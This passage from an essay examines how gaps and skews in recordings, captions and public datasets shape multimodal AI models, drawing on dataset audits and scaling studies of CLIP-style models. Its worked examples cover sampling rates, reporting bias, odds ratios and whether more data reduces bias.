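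Passing the test would not show that a model can get such a description from recordings alone. The literature of 1911 already contained special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable over small distances, so the model would be extending human theories. It would also lack some of the evidence that convinced physicists, such as the bending of starlight measured in 1919. The examiners would recognise the right answer because they already knew it. A model that was right about gravity could also still be wrong about other things, such as the colour of church bells.

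Failure would be hard to interpret, because there may not be enough old text to train a capable model. *Introducing talkie* presents a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, the largest such model its developers knew of. That text could include discussions of general relativity, so the model cannot be used for the test. The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) reports that the collection could grow to more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model on a par with GPT-3.5. That is far behind today's best models, and a collection that stopped at 1911 would be smaller still.

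Developers can also give away part of the answer without meaning to. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* was first trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Further training rewarded it for reasoning about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. People now know that this puzzle led to a new theory, but physicists at the time had to work out which of many odd results mattered.

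As a cleaner alternative, *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws. Because researchers would write these laws themselves, the systems could not find them in old books, and the researchers could check the systems' answers. Researchers could also let the systems choose their own experiments, such as releasing an object from rest. The paper argues that if AI systems found simple laws in these worlds but made no comparable discoveries in the real one, we would learn something about the state of physics as well as about AI.

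## Which parts of the world do the recordings leave out?

A model trained only on circular orbits can't distinguish gravity from the pull of a spring, because the recordings leave out the motion that would show the difference. Recordings of everyday life also have gaps, many of which arise long before a developer collects the files.

When a musician plays the gonje, a one-stringed fiddle, at a wedding in northern Ghana, the music can reach a model only if a guest owns a phone, decides to record, and puts the file where someone who builds datasets will find it. Even then, the phone discards part of the sound, and the guest's caption leaves out most of what is in the picture.

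Small differences at these stages multiply. Suppose that 90 per cent of weddings in one country have a guest with a suitable phone, that someone films the music at 20 per cent of those weddings, and that 10 per cent of the films end up on a public website. In another country, the figures are 50, 10 and 2 per cent. The chance that a wedding's music appears online is then

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.018 in one country

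0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001 in the other

The difference is a factor of 18, although no single stage differs by more than a factor of five.

### Who records, and what they choose

Records of wild animals and plants suggest how uneven recording is. *SEABAD* (2026), which presents a collection of tropical bird sounds, reports that more than 70 per cent of the world's records of where species occur come from Europe and North America. These continents have less than a third of the land, so a square kilometre there has on average more than four and a half times as many records as one elsewhere. They have only about a sixth of the world's people, so coverage per person is uneven too.

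Sound archives are skewed in the same way. *An open dataset for research on audio field recording archives* (2013) describes recordings from Freesound, a European website where anyone can upload sounds. About 40 per cent of the files had a location, and these were most concentrated in Europe, with few from Africa or Russia. A newer collection of animal sounds, iNatSounds, over-represents Western countries and the Northern Hemisphere, according to *Bioacoustic Geolocation* (2025). Models trained on such collections often do poorly in the tropics, where the animals and background noise are different.

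People also choose which moments to keep. *SEABAD*, a dataset meant to fill the tropical gap, takes many of its recordings from Xeno-Canto, a website where birdwatchers share and rate recordings. About 92 per cent of the final dataset has one of the two best quality ratings, A or B. A program then cut out three seconds around the loudest part of the song. This makes sense for teaching a model what a bird sounds like, but a real rainforest is full of faint, distant and overlapping calls, which birdwatchers rate badly or don't upload.

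Even a collection that its makers balanced by region can be narrow. Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, used 3,600 photographs, 100 for each of 36 languages, taken in places where people speak that language. Of the 100 from Ukrainian-speaking places, 17 showed the same large protest. People are more likely to photograph a protest than an ordinary day in the same square, so a model could learn from these pictures that Ukrainians protest far more often than they do.

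### What microphones and cameras keep

A digital recorder measures air pressure at regular intervals. It needs more than two measurements per vibration to capture a tone, so

highest frequency kept = measurements per second / 2

Music files usually contain 44,100 measurements a second, so they keep frequencies up to 22,050 hertz (vibrations per second), slightly above the highest tone a young person can hear. Models often receive fewer measurements. Google's Gemma 4 12B receives 16,000 a second, so nothing above 8,000 hertz reaches it. *Enhance audio generation controllability through representation similarity regularization* (2023) used the same rate for 4,000 hours of sound effects, some from the BBC.

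No amount of training can recover what this rate loses. At 16,000 readings a second, a tone of 9,000 hertz gives exactly the same readings as a tone of 7,000 hertz, because for every whole number n

cos(2π × 9,000 × n / 16,000) = cos(2π × 7,000 × n / 16,000)

Software removes everything above 8,000 hertz before it reduces the number of readings, because those sounds would otherwise appear in the recording as false lower ones. Speech remains easy to understand, but the songs of many insects lose their upper part or disappear. Most of the calls bats navigate by are above 20,000 hertz, so even a music file omits them.

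Engineers design cameras around human senses as well. The three colour channels imitate the cone cells of the eye. Most cameras also have a filter that blocks infrared light, because the sensor would otherwise register it and the colours would look wrong to people. Common picture formats store colour in less detail than brightness, since people hardly notice the difference. Audio formats such as MP3 discard quiet sounds that people can't hear over louder ones. A file can therefore seem perfect to people and still lack things that a bee or a bat would have noticed.

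A format can also suit one musical tradition better than others. MIDI, which stores notes instead of sound, is built around the piano's twelve notes per octave. *Anticipatory Music Transformer* (2023) describes a composing model that learned from MIDI files and uses the same scale. According to the paper, the model cannot express the quarter tones of Persian music, the continuous slides of Carnatic music from southern India, or the 53 steps into which Turkish theory divides the octave. On average, between four and five Turkish pitches have to share one note. A Persian quarter tone falls about halfway between two notes, so the nearest available note is off by about as much as possible.

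An ordinary sound recording would preserve these pitches, but converting the sound into notes loses them. This matters because about half of the 244 papers on generating music surveyed in *Missing Melodies* (Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury, 2024) worked with notes or similar symbols.

### What people leave out of captions

The wedding guest might post a photograph with the caption "What a day!" Hardly anyone would write "a man with a one-stringed fiddle to the left of two women, after the ceremony, with no rain", even if all of it were true.

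Reporting bias is the difference between how often something is true and how often people say it. One can write it as

frequency in text = how often it is true × how often people mention it when it is true

Suppose 900 of 1,000 photographed bananas are yellow and 100 are green. People writing captions mention the colour of 20 per cent of the green ones but only 1 per cent of the yellow ones, because everybody expects bananas to be yellow. The captions then contain "yellow banana" 9 times and "green banana" 20 times. A model that learned only from the captions could not tell whether green bananas were common or just worth mentioning, because both would produce the same text.

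*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studies four things that people tend to omit from captions: position, number, negation and time. It explains these omissions using the philosopher Paul Grice's argument that people in conversation try to say what is true, relevant and clear, and no more than the listener needs.

Captions often leave out where things are, how many there are, what is absent and what happens next. Most people write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat to the left of a dog", because the longer caption suggests that the cat's position matters and leaves it unclear whether "left" means the viewer's left or the dog's. Counting six cats takes more effort than writing "a group of cats", and few readers care about the exact number. Nobody mentions that a picture of a cat contains no parrots, because the list of absent things would never end. It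 would also be odd to caption a photograph of a boy throwing a ball by saying that the ball will come down afterwards.

To estimate how rare such statements are, Kamath and colleagues searched several collections of captions for words such as "left of", "three", "not" and "before". The collections were LAION-2B, which has about two billion pictures with text from the web; COCO, for which paid workers wrote the captions; and the training data of two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. The researchers then checked samples of 100 by hand, since "under" might come from an advertisement for jeans under $25. In LAION-2B, 8.8 per cent of captions contained a number word, but only about a fifth of those in the sample gave the number of things in the picture, which leaves an estimated 1.7 per cent of all captions.

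| Estimated share of captions (per cent) | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo training data | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

Only about 0.1 per cent of LAION's two billion captions describe position, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 per cent. Even two million captions about position may not be enough to learn from, partly because contrastive training lets a model ignore "left of" whenever "cat" and "dog" are enough to pick out the right caption.

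Tests compared 32 versions of CLIP that differed in size, length of training and number of captions, from 80 million to two billion. Greater scale helped clearly with counting and slightly with negation, but not with position or time. On negation, CLIP models did worse than guessing because they ignored the word "not". Given a picture of a red chair, such a model would choose "a chair that is not red" over "a chair that is not blue".

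But the study's title is too sweeping. LLaVA-1.5's score on position rose from 38 to 62 per cent when its developers nearly doubled its size. Most of the leading commercial models of 2024 scored above 90 per cent on position, although the best of them reached only 65 per cent on negation. Their developers don't publish the training captions, so it is unclear whether these models improved through scale or through captions that supplied the missing facts. The study tested none of the much stronger models of 2026. Its evidence is best for models that learn only by matching pictures with text from the web.

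People supply the missing facts when asked. Kamath and colleagues had workers describe the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under COCO's original instructions, which forbid describing what might have happened before or afterwards, two captions contained a negation and two mentioned time. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of fact, 52 captions contained a negation and 44 mentioned time. When the instructions asked for longer captions instead, workers wrote 50 captions of at least 50 words each, which gave more positions and numbers but contained no negations or references to time. This may be one reason why, in the comparisons of image and language models, longer captions stopped helping beyond a certain length.

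Developers sometimes delete such facts even when people have supplied them. *Enhance audio generation controllability through representation similarity regularization* removed numbers and "stop words" from its sound-effect captions. Stop words are very common words that many text programs ignore, and lists of them usually include "not", "before", "after" and "under". "Two dogs bark after a door slams" might become "dog bark door slam", which would also describe one dog barking before the door slams.

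### The same picture in other languages

Some omissions depend on the language. Berger and Ponti compared captions of the same photographs in 31 languages. When a photograph contained an animal, food or a person, about two-thirds of captions mentioned it, and this varied fairly little between languages. Hardly any captions mentioned jewellery when it was present. Languages differed most in how often their captions mentioned the background, such as the sky, plants and mountains.

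That dataset had only two caption writers per language, so what looks like a habit of Finnish speakers could just be a habit of those two writers. For English and Japanese, Berger and Ponti used a much larger set of about 120,000 photographs, each with about five captions in each language. Japanese captions mentioned clothing about twice as often as English ones, while English captions mentioned buildings about 1.4 times as often as Japanese ones. Even if both sets of captions are accurate, a model trained on the Japanese captions would learn a different idea of what is worth noticing than a model trained on the English ones.

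Speakers of all 31 languages named more things in photographs from Japanese-speaking places than in photographs from English-speaking places, so the difference comes partly from the scenes and not only from language. The researchers left out Bengali, Maori, Cusco Quechua, Swahili and Telugu because they had to translate every caption into English for their analysis and could not rely on the translation software for those languages.

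In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) compared the objects and relations mentioned in captions in seven languages for the same 3,600 photographs. On average, captions in any two languages shared 63 per cent of their objects but only 40 per cent of their relations, such as who is holding what. Together, three captions in three different languages named 46 per cent more objects and 66 per cent more relations than three captions in one language. Part of this difference may come from having more writers, since there were only two per language. But captions that AI models wrote in different languages also named 22 per cent more objects than those they wrote in one language, which can't be due to the habits of individual writers.

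Captions of the same photograph can give different numbers even when nobody has miscounted. *A Large-Scale Multilingual Study of Visual Constraints on Linguistic Selection of Descriptions* (2023) looked at 46 photographs for which captions in different languages consistently gave different numbers. One of the main reasons was that some captions counted everyone together while others split the group by sex, age or role. "Three people" and "two women and a man" can describe the same scene, but a program that compares the numbers will find a disagreement.

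Training on more languages can't supply information that speakers of every language leave out. Kamath and colleagues tested a version of CLIP whose training data included captions translated from other languages. It did worse than the English-only version on position, number and time. Its accuracy on negation was 16 per cent, up from 12 per cent for the English-only version but below the 25 per cent that guessing would give.

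Descriptions of sound are often worse than descriptions of pictures. For *Sound Check*, Agnew, Barnett and colleagues (2025) listened to samples from AudioSet, a widely used collection of two million ten-second clips from YouTube. A clip labelled "bicycle" might show a bicycle but contain no sound of one. The label "speech" did not distinguish between languages, or between a person talking to the camera and a conversation in the background. The researchers also found non-Western music labelled "funny music". If the gonje got that label, a model trained to match sounds with labels would learn somebody's reaction to the instrument as if it were a property of the sound.

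### What reaches a dataset

A recording that stays on someone's phone can't enter a public dataset. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) audited 3,916 datasets released between 1990 and 2024 to find out where the data came from. They belong to the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers who trace the origins of training data.

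YouTube supplied 71 per cent of the video hours and 69 per cent of the speech hours. Until about 2018, speech data came mostly from telephone calls, audiobooks and people whom researchers had recruited to talk. The move to YouTube brought in many more speakers and situations, but it also made one company's website the main source of speech and video in public datasets. Events that nobody films and uploads to YouTube are now unlikely to be included.

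The organisations that build the datasets are also concentrated in a few places. Organisations in North America and Europe account for 93 per cent of text tokens, 61 per cent of speech hours and 60 per cent of video hours. African and South American organisations account for less than 0.2 per cent of each.

Longpre and colleagues measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 if all countries contribute equally and close to 1 if one contributes nearly everything. For n countries,

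Gini = sum of the differences between all pairs of countries / (2 × n² × average contribution)

where each pair counts twice, once in each direction. If four countries contribute 97, 1, 1 and 1 hours, the differences add up to 576 and the average is 25, so the coefficient is 576 / (2 × 16 × 25), or 0.72. The audit found 0.74 for video, 0.86 for speech and 0.92 for text. None of these had changed significantly since 2013, although the number of contributing countries rose every year. There is no contradiction in this. If all four countries in the example double their output, the smaller ones have twice as much data and the coefficient is still 0.72.

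Despite its size, the audit has limited coverage. It includes only public datasets, so it can't show what is in the million or more hours of audio that OpenAI has reported using. Its text is post-training data, which developers use to teach a language model to follow instructions, so it omits the far larger body of text the model learns from first. Its speech comes from speech recognition datasets, and it includes no still images.

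The figures for continents also describe the datasets' creators rather than their content. Longpre and colleagues assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters, so a Californian university's collection of Ghanaian wedding films would count as American. Asian organisations account for 39 per cent of the speech, mostly because of a single dataset, YODAS, whose recordings come from YouTube. The audit is therefore good evidence about who decides what goes into public datasets, but only indirect evidence about whose lives the recordings contain. Under Sandra Harding's idea of "strong objectivity", researchers should examine who makes those decisions.

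### Parliaments, pianos and very little else

Audio datasets used in research contain mostly speech and music. Agnew and colleagues examined 175 datasets that researchers had used in papers from a single year. They contained about 574,000 hours of speech, 74,000 hours of music and 37,000 hours, or about 5 per cent of the total, of all other sounds, including rain, traffic, animals and machines. According to *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (2023), only 4 of roughly 170 papers on generating audio were about sounds other than speech and music.

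The speech is narrow as well. About 400,000 hours, more than half of all the audio, come from the European Parliament, but only a small part of this has transcripts, and researchers use it much less than its size suggests. Another common source is LibriVox, where volunteers read aloud books that are out of copyright and often more than a century old. Of the 77 speech datasets whose languages Agnew and colleagues examined, 50 contained only English. Longpre and colleagues, who counted different datasets, had found that YouTube was the main source of speech. Neither collection is a fair sample of how people talk at home.

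For music, *Missing Melodies* surveyed 152 papers that introduced datasets, totalling more than a million hours. Its regional figures include 6,128 hours of European music and 28 hours of African music. The Global South, in which the researchers include Africa, Latin America, Oceania, the Middle East, and South and Central Asia, had 14.6 per cent. *Music for All*, a later paper from the same group (Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), gives only 5.7 per cent for the same regions. Neither percentage is reliable, because the earlier paper's regional hours add up to about 11,500, or roughly 1 per cent of the music surveyed. African music is so scarce that the shortage probably doesn't depend on the method of counting.

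The datasets contained nearly seven times as much music from Europe as from the United States and its neighbours, even though that region's 50 most-viewed songs had about 60 times as many YouTube views as Europe's, so popularity does not explain the pattern. *Missing Melodies* attributes the gap to copyright, since much European classical music is free to use and most American pop is not. East Asian music was also well represented, so the division is not simply between Western music and the rest.

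These gaps affect what models can do. *Universal Music Representations?* (2025) found that music models performed worse on music that was culturally more distant from Western traditions. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) compared real and generated music from 79 countries and found that models asked for a regional genre often produced something closer to mainstream music. For example, a request for an Indian raga might produce a Western pop tune played on a sitar.

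A modest amount of extra data can help, but not reliably. Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues trained two music generators further on 19 hours of Hindustani classical music and 97 hours of Turkish makam. Listeners' ratings of one model improved by 8 per cent for the Hindustani music, and ratings of the other improved by 4 per cent for the makam. The researchers concluded that not every model can adapt to every genre.

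The tools used to grade such models have gaps too. Researchers often judge generated music automatically, by comparing its representation in a standard sound model with that of real music. *Missing Melodies* checked the training clips of two of these sound models. Guitar, piano or drums appeared in 52 per cent of the clips for one and 68 per cent for the other, while sitar, tabla, accordion and bagpipes together appeared in less than 3 per cent. Accordion and bagpipes are European folk instruments, so some European music is poorly represented too. The paper infers that the scores will be less trustworthy for music with these instruments, which is plausible, but it did not measure the effect.

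### The view from a satellite

The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most of the world's land every few days, whether or not anyone visits or finds it interesting. Measured by area, their coverage is far more even than that of any website.

*PSM* (2024) pairs sounds with overhead images of the places where they were recorded. Its researchers collected the sounds from four websites, including more than 450,000 from iNaturalist, where people share observations of wildlife. For each sound they downloaded two images, one of a square 900 metres across at 0.6 metres per pixel and one of a square 12.8 kilometres across at 10 metres per pixel. They could have downloaded similar images for almost any village on earth, but they had sounds only from places where someone had uploaded a recording.

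Satellites cover the world evenly, but they measure very little about each place. At a resolution of 10 metres, the whole wedding party might fit into a few pixels, and no picture from orbit contains the music, the couple's names or the reason for the gathering. Sentinel-2 passes over at about half past ten in the morning, so it would miss a wedding in the evening. The coarser pictures in *PSM* came from a "cloudless" map, which combines images from different days to remove clouds, so a storm over the town would be missing from it.

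Scientific instruments on the ground also avoid some gaps but leave others. An automatic recorder in a forest runs whether or not a bird is singing, so its recordings don't reflect a birdwatcher's preference for clear songs. But people choose where to put the recorders, and *SEABAD* notes that most are in temperate regions. The simulations used to train chemistry models can include materials that nobody has found useful or beautiful, but they record little beyond the positions of the atoms, the energy and the forces.

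Combining satellite images with recordings can fill some gaps. *PSM* trains a model to predict what a place sounds like from its satellite image, including places without any recordings. This may work well for wind in a pine forest, because pine forests that look alike from above probably sound alike. For a village in northern Ghana, the model has to rely on recordings that people have uploaded from other villages that look similar from above. The satellite image would not show that people in this village play the gonje.

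## Does more data make the skew smaller?

Collecting more recordings may help fill gaps like these, depending on how the collection is skewed, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose that two regions have equally many weddings and that couples marry in either white or red. The shares of all weddings are:

| | White | Red |
|---|---|---|
| First region | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Second region | 0.1 | 0.4 |

White weddings outnumber red ones four to one in the first region, and it is the other way round in the second. The odds ratio measures how strongly colour and region go together:

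odds ratio = (0.4 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 16

If people in the first region upload nine times as many wedding photographs, the shares in the collection become 0.72 and 0.18 for the first region and 0.02 and 0.08 for the second. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of "red" and "second region", which a contrastive model learns to approximate, rises from 0.47 to 1.12. But the odds ratio is (0.72 × 0.08) / (0.18 × 0.02), which is still 16. Because this is a skew in amounts, a developer can undo it by counting each photograph from the second region nine times, if the photographs come with locations.

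Suppose instead that a white wedding in the second region is four times as likely to be photographed as any other wedding in either region, perhaps because many white weddings there take place in hotels with foreign guests. For every 400 white and 100 red weddings from the first region, the collection then has 400 white and 400 red ones from the second. The odds ratio falls to (400 × 400) / (100 × 400), or 4. This is a skew in associations, and more photographs of the same kind don't reduce it. They only narrow the 95 per cent confidence interval around the wrong odds ratio, from 3.1 to 5.2 with 1,300 photographs to 3.97 to 4.03 with 1.3 million.

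Giving the second region more weight doesn't help either, because half of its photographed weddings would still be white. Counting its red weddings four times would correct the skew, but the photographs alone don't show that four is the right factor, because the same collection could have come from a region where half of all weddings really are white.

### A hundred billion pictures

A larger collection with the same proportions still has more examples of everything, including rare things. To find out how much this helps, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind gathered 100 billion pictures with accompanying text from the web, removing only harmful pictures and personal information. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on the whole collection with models trained on random samples of one billion and ten billion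 pairs. Random sampling gives all three collections essentially the same skew. Each model processed 100 billion pairs in total, so models trained on the smallest collection went through it a hundred times, while those trained on the largest went through it once. Models of the same size therefore needed the same amount of computing and differed only in how many different pictures they received.

Increasing the training data from ten billion to a hundred billion pairs made no significant difference on benchmarks of mostly Western pictures, but it did on tests with pictures from many parts of the world. The table gives some results for the largest model. ImageNet is a standard test of object recognition, Dollar Street contains photographs of household items from homes around the world, and GeoDE contains everyday objects from six world regions.

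| Accuracy (per cent) | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, ImageNet | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| Recognising objects, Dollar Street | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Recognising objects, GeoDE | 94.0 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Telling where a picture is from, Dollar Street | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| Telling which region a picture is from, GeoDE | 45.4 | 52.4 | 55.3 |

The last tenfold increase in data improved the model's accuracy at telling places apart much more than its accuracy at recognising objects. Recognition on GeoDE was already too accurate to improve much, but on Dollar Street the model still got almost half the objects wrong. The contrast is even clearer in the middle-sized model, whose accuracy at locating Dollar Street photographs rose from 35.9 to 41.7 per cent while its accuracy at recognising the objects in them fell from 51.9 to 51.0 per cent.

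Locating a photograph and recognising what it shows are different abilities. A model can get better at locating photographs by learning that red weddings usually come from the second region, but that doesn't help it recognise a red wedding as a wedding. Representing the place is not a flaw, since an objective description can include the viewpoint. But Wang and colleagues group both abilities under "cultural diversity", which makes the improvement sound more even across the two than it was.

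Ten times as much data also did little to help models recognise objects in pictures of poorer homes. The largest model recognised 34 per cent of the objects in homes from the lowest income group and 66 per cent in homes from the highest. The gap was 32 points with one billion pairs and 33 with ten billion. The gap between the best and worst regions in GeoDE did shrink, from 3.0 to 2.7 points for the largest model and from 4.0 to 2.8 for the middle-sized one. Wang and colleagues conclude that scale reduces such disparities, which seems right for regions but not for incomes.

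Gender associations did not improve with more data. When the models had to label random ImageNet pictures either "male" or "female", they chose "male" 83 to 88 per cent of the time, with no consistent change as the data grew. The largest model's associations between gender and occupations such as "secretary" and "manager" were no weaker with a hundred billion pairs than with ten billion. We would expect this from the wedding calculation, because if captions tend to link managers with men, a random collection ten times as large contains the same tendency.

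### How much data does a rare thing need?

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, occurred in five collections of pictures and captions. They compared these counts with how well 34 models recognised, retrieved or drew the concepts. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

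accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀ (number of examples)

Say b is 10 percentage points, and a model recognises something correctly 30 per cent of the time after 1,000 examples. It would need 10,000 examples to reach 40 per cent and a million to reach 60. The pattern remained when the researchers removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test pictures, so near-copies don't explain it.

The formula also implies that adding data in the same proportions leaves the accuracy gap between common and rare things unchanged. If one region has nine times as many pictures as another, its accuracy is about 9.5 points higher (10 × log₁₀ 9). Ten times as much data for both regions raises each one's accuracy by 10 points, so the gap stays at about 9.5. The gap narrows only when accuracy for the common things approaches a ceiling and stops following the formula.

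Something like this may have happened with languages in the DeepMind experiment. Telugu, a language of southern India, accounts for 0.036 per cent of the web pages in the collection. Going from ten to a hundred billion pairs raised the largest model's accuracy at finding the right Telugu caption for a picture from 26.9 to 34.7 per cent. In English, it rose only from 48.6 to 50.4 per cent. Accuracy in Telugu was just 3.6 per cent when one billion pairs were used a hundred times each, so the improvement required different examples, not just more training.

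Data from another website may not fill the gaps. Udandarao and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the concepts they studied were very rare relative to the size of the collections. Concept counts in four collections correlated at 0.63 to 0.97, although their makers had gathered and filtered the data in quite different ways. When the researchers tested 40 CLIP models on 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and a bird called the tropical kingbird, accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, but the gap seemed to narrow as model capacity increased.

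Counting single concepts can understate how much data is needed, because concepts also appear in unusual combinations. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested CLIP models on artificial pictures that each combined two concepts. They ranked the pictures by PMI, which measures how much more often the two concepts appeared together in the training captions than chance would predict. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the top 5 per cent of pictures than for the bottom 5 per cent. A model may therefore recognise a common object less reliably when it appears with something it is rarely paired with. The 4,029 concepts form about eight million pairs, and even a very large collection will have few pictures of most of these pairs.

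*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) is more encouraging. It reports that how often each object appears separately in the training data predicts how well CLIP handles the combination. If so, more pictures of the gonje and more pictures of weddings would both help a model handle a picture of a gonje at a wedding, even if the two never appeared together in training. The two findings are compatible, because how often the objects appear separately and how often they appear together could both matter.

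Extra pictures help a model learn a property less if their captions don't mention it. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) compared groups of visual properties, such as weather and camera angle. CLIP models generally did better on the groups mentioned more often in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs.

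### Choosing what to keep and what to repeat

Many developers filter web data before training, often with a CLIP model that scores how well each picture fits its caption. Wang and colleagues used such a filter to select five billion English picture-caption pairs and compared them with five billion random English pairs. They also tried a filter they had trained on web data in many languages.

The CLIP filter reduced the average error on the Western benchmarks from 23.2 to 22.1 per cent but raised it on the cultural tests from 49.5 to 55.0 per cent. The other filter raised the error on the cultural tests to 61.8 per cent without improving the Western average. A filter can't reliably judge whether a caption matches a photograph of something that was rare in its own training data. For example, it may give a low score to a photograph correctly captioned as a gonje, and so exclude it from the new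 model's training data.

The filters again affected telling places apart more than recognising objects. Accuracy at locating Dollar Street photographs was 27 per cent without a filter, 17 per cent with the CLIP filter and 12 per cent with the second filter. Accuracy at recognising the household objects fell by two points with the CLIP filter and rose by two with the second. However, the second filter sharply reduced accuracy at recognising landmarks, from 56 to 30 per cent.

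Developers can also repeat rare data during training. Wang and colleagues took seven languages that together made up only 0.8 per cent of the data and raised each to 1 per cent of what the model received. With the full collection, the middle-sized model's average accuracy at matching pictures and captions in these languages rose from 25.0 to 29.9 per cent, while its accuracy in the more common languages fell slightly, from 54.6 to 54.3 per cent. Accuracy rose a lot in Swahili and Filipino but barely changed in Hindi, which was originally the most common of the seven.

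The model still failed almost completely on Maori. Its accuracy at finding the right picture for a Maori caption rose from 0.4 to 3.8 per cent. Only about 0.001 per cent of the pages were in Maori, so the 100 billion image-text pairs included roughly a million in that language. Raising Maori's share of training to 1 per cent meant using each of those pairs about a thousand times. Repetition corrects the skew in how much Maori the model sees, but it adds no information beyond the original million pairs.

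Repetition works better when the rare material is varied enough. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that groups similar pictures into clusters, then uses small clusters more often and large ones less often. A model trained this way on LAION-400M did better on rare concepts than a comparison model that had processed twice as many pictures, with hardly any loss on common concepts. Some common concepts still had low scores, so the relation between frequency and accuracy is only rough.

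A better balance of languages doesn't necessarily reduce stereotypes. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) found that versions of CLIP extended to more languages were better at retrieving pictures but also reproduced more social stereotypes. Captions in another language supply new associations, which may be as skewed as the English ones.

### Do larger models exaggerate less?

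Huh and colleagues accept that large models can exaggerate biases in their training data, but they predict from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis that the exaggeration will shrink as models get larger. A larger model would still be biased, but its bias would match that of the data more closely. They also expect larger models to make fewer false statements, provided the training data are diverse and lose little information.

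In the first region, 80 per cent of weddings are white. When asked for weddings from that region, a model that draws white ones 80 per cent of the time reflects the data, and one that draws them 95 per cent of the time amplifies the pattern. But even a model that has learned the 80 per cent exactly can amplify it in its answers. If it has to guess the colour of each wedding without a picture, its best guess is always "white", so all its answers are white. The prediction can therefore hold for what a model represents even when it fails for the model's answers.

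A slight preference can decide almost every forced choice, so choosing "male" for about 85 per cent of random pictures doesn't mean that 85 per cent of the people in the training data were men. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million images of people in that collection by apparent gender. The classifiers labelled 42 per cent as men, 35 per cent as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed.

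The researchers then took more than two thousand words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they measured the share of women in pictures whose captions contained it, and compared that share with how strongly CLIP associated the word with women. A straight-line formula based on the captions explained between 57 and 71 per cent of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test pictures. It explained about 64 per cent of the variation in the share of women drawn by Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data.

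This is good evidence that much of the bias comes from the data, but it doesn't show that the models' bias is the same size as the data's. A straight line would still fit perfectly if a generator doubled every share's distance from 50 per cent, turning 60 per cent women into 70 and 40 into 30.

LAION-400M also has skewed associations like the one in the wedding example. People the classifier labelled Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as their overall share would predict. Girrbach and colleagues cite two earlier audits that found more bias with a successor dataset of about two billion pairs. The successor was not just a larger random sample of the same data, so its associations could be more skewed or less.

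Experiments on model size give mixed results. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), which Huh and colleagues cite, trained image networks on data with a known bias. As the networks' capacity grew, they amplified the bias less at first, then more. Reducing the training data at first increased amplification, but very small training sets reduced it. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) gives a mathematical account in which the effect of the number of parameters depends on the imbalance between groups and on penalties used in training, so we should not expect a single trend with size.

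In newer comparisons, the effect of model size also varies by model family. *Melange* (2026) measured the gap between models' fairness scores on text and on pictures. The gap shrank steadily in the Qwen2.5-VL family, from 0.345 for the smallest model to 0.098 for the largest. It showed no clear trend in the InternVL3.5 family, where a model with 38 billion parameters had the largest gap of all the models tested. *Edu-MMBias* (2026), which tests for social bias in educational settings, found that bias fell with size in the LLaVA family, but in the Qwen3-VL family it peaked at eight billion parameters and then declined.

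*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models related to CLIP. One of its tests uses pictures of cars pasted onto backgrounds, such as a pickup truck on a city street beside a traffic light. The model has to classify the car as an urban or a country type, and its score is its accuracy on the worst of eight combinations of car, background and nearby object. The number of parameters correlated with accuracy on ImageNet at 0.68 but with this score at only 0.05. In comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger one scored 4.2 points lower on average, but it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so size made no consistent difference.

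The amount of training data mattered more, with a correlation of 0.41, but its effect may have a limit. For one unfiltered web collection, the average rose from 21 per cent for models trained on 13 million pairs to 62 per cent for a billion, and was 61 per cent for 12.8 billion.

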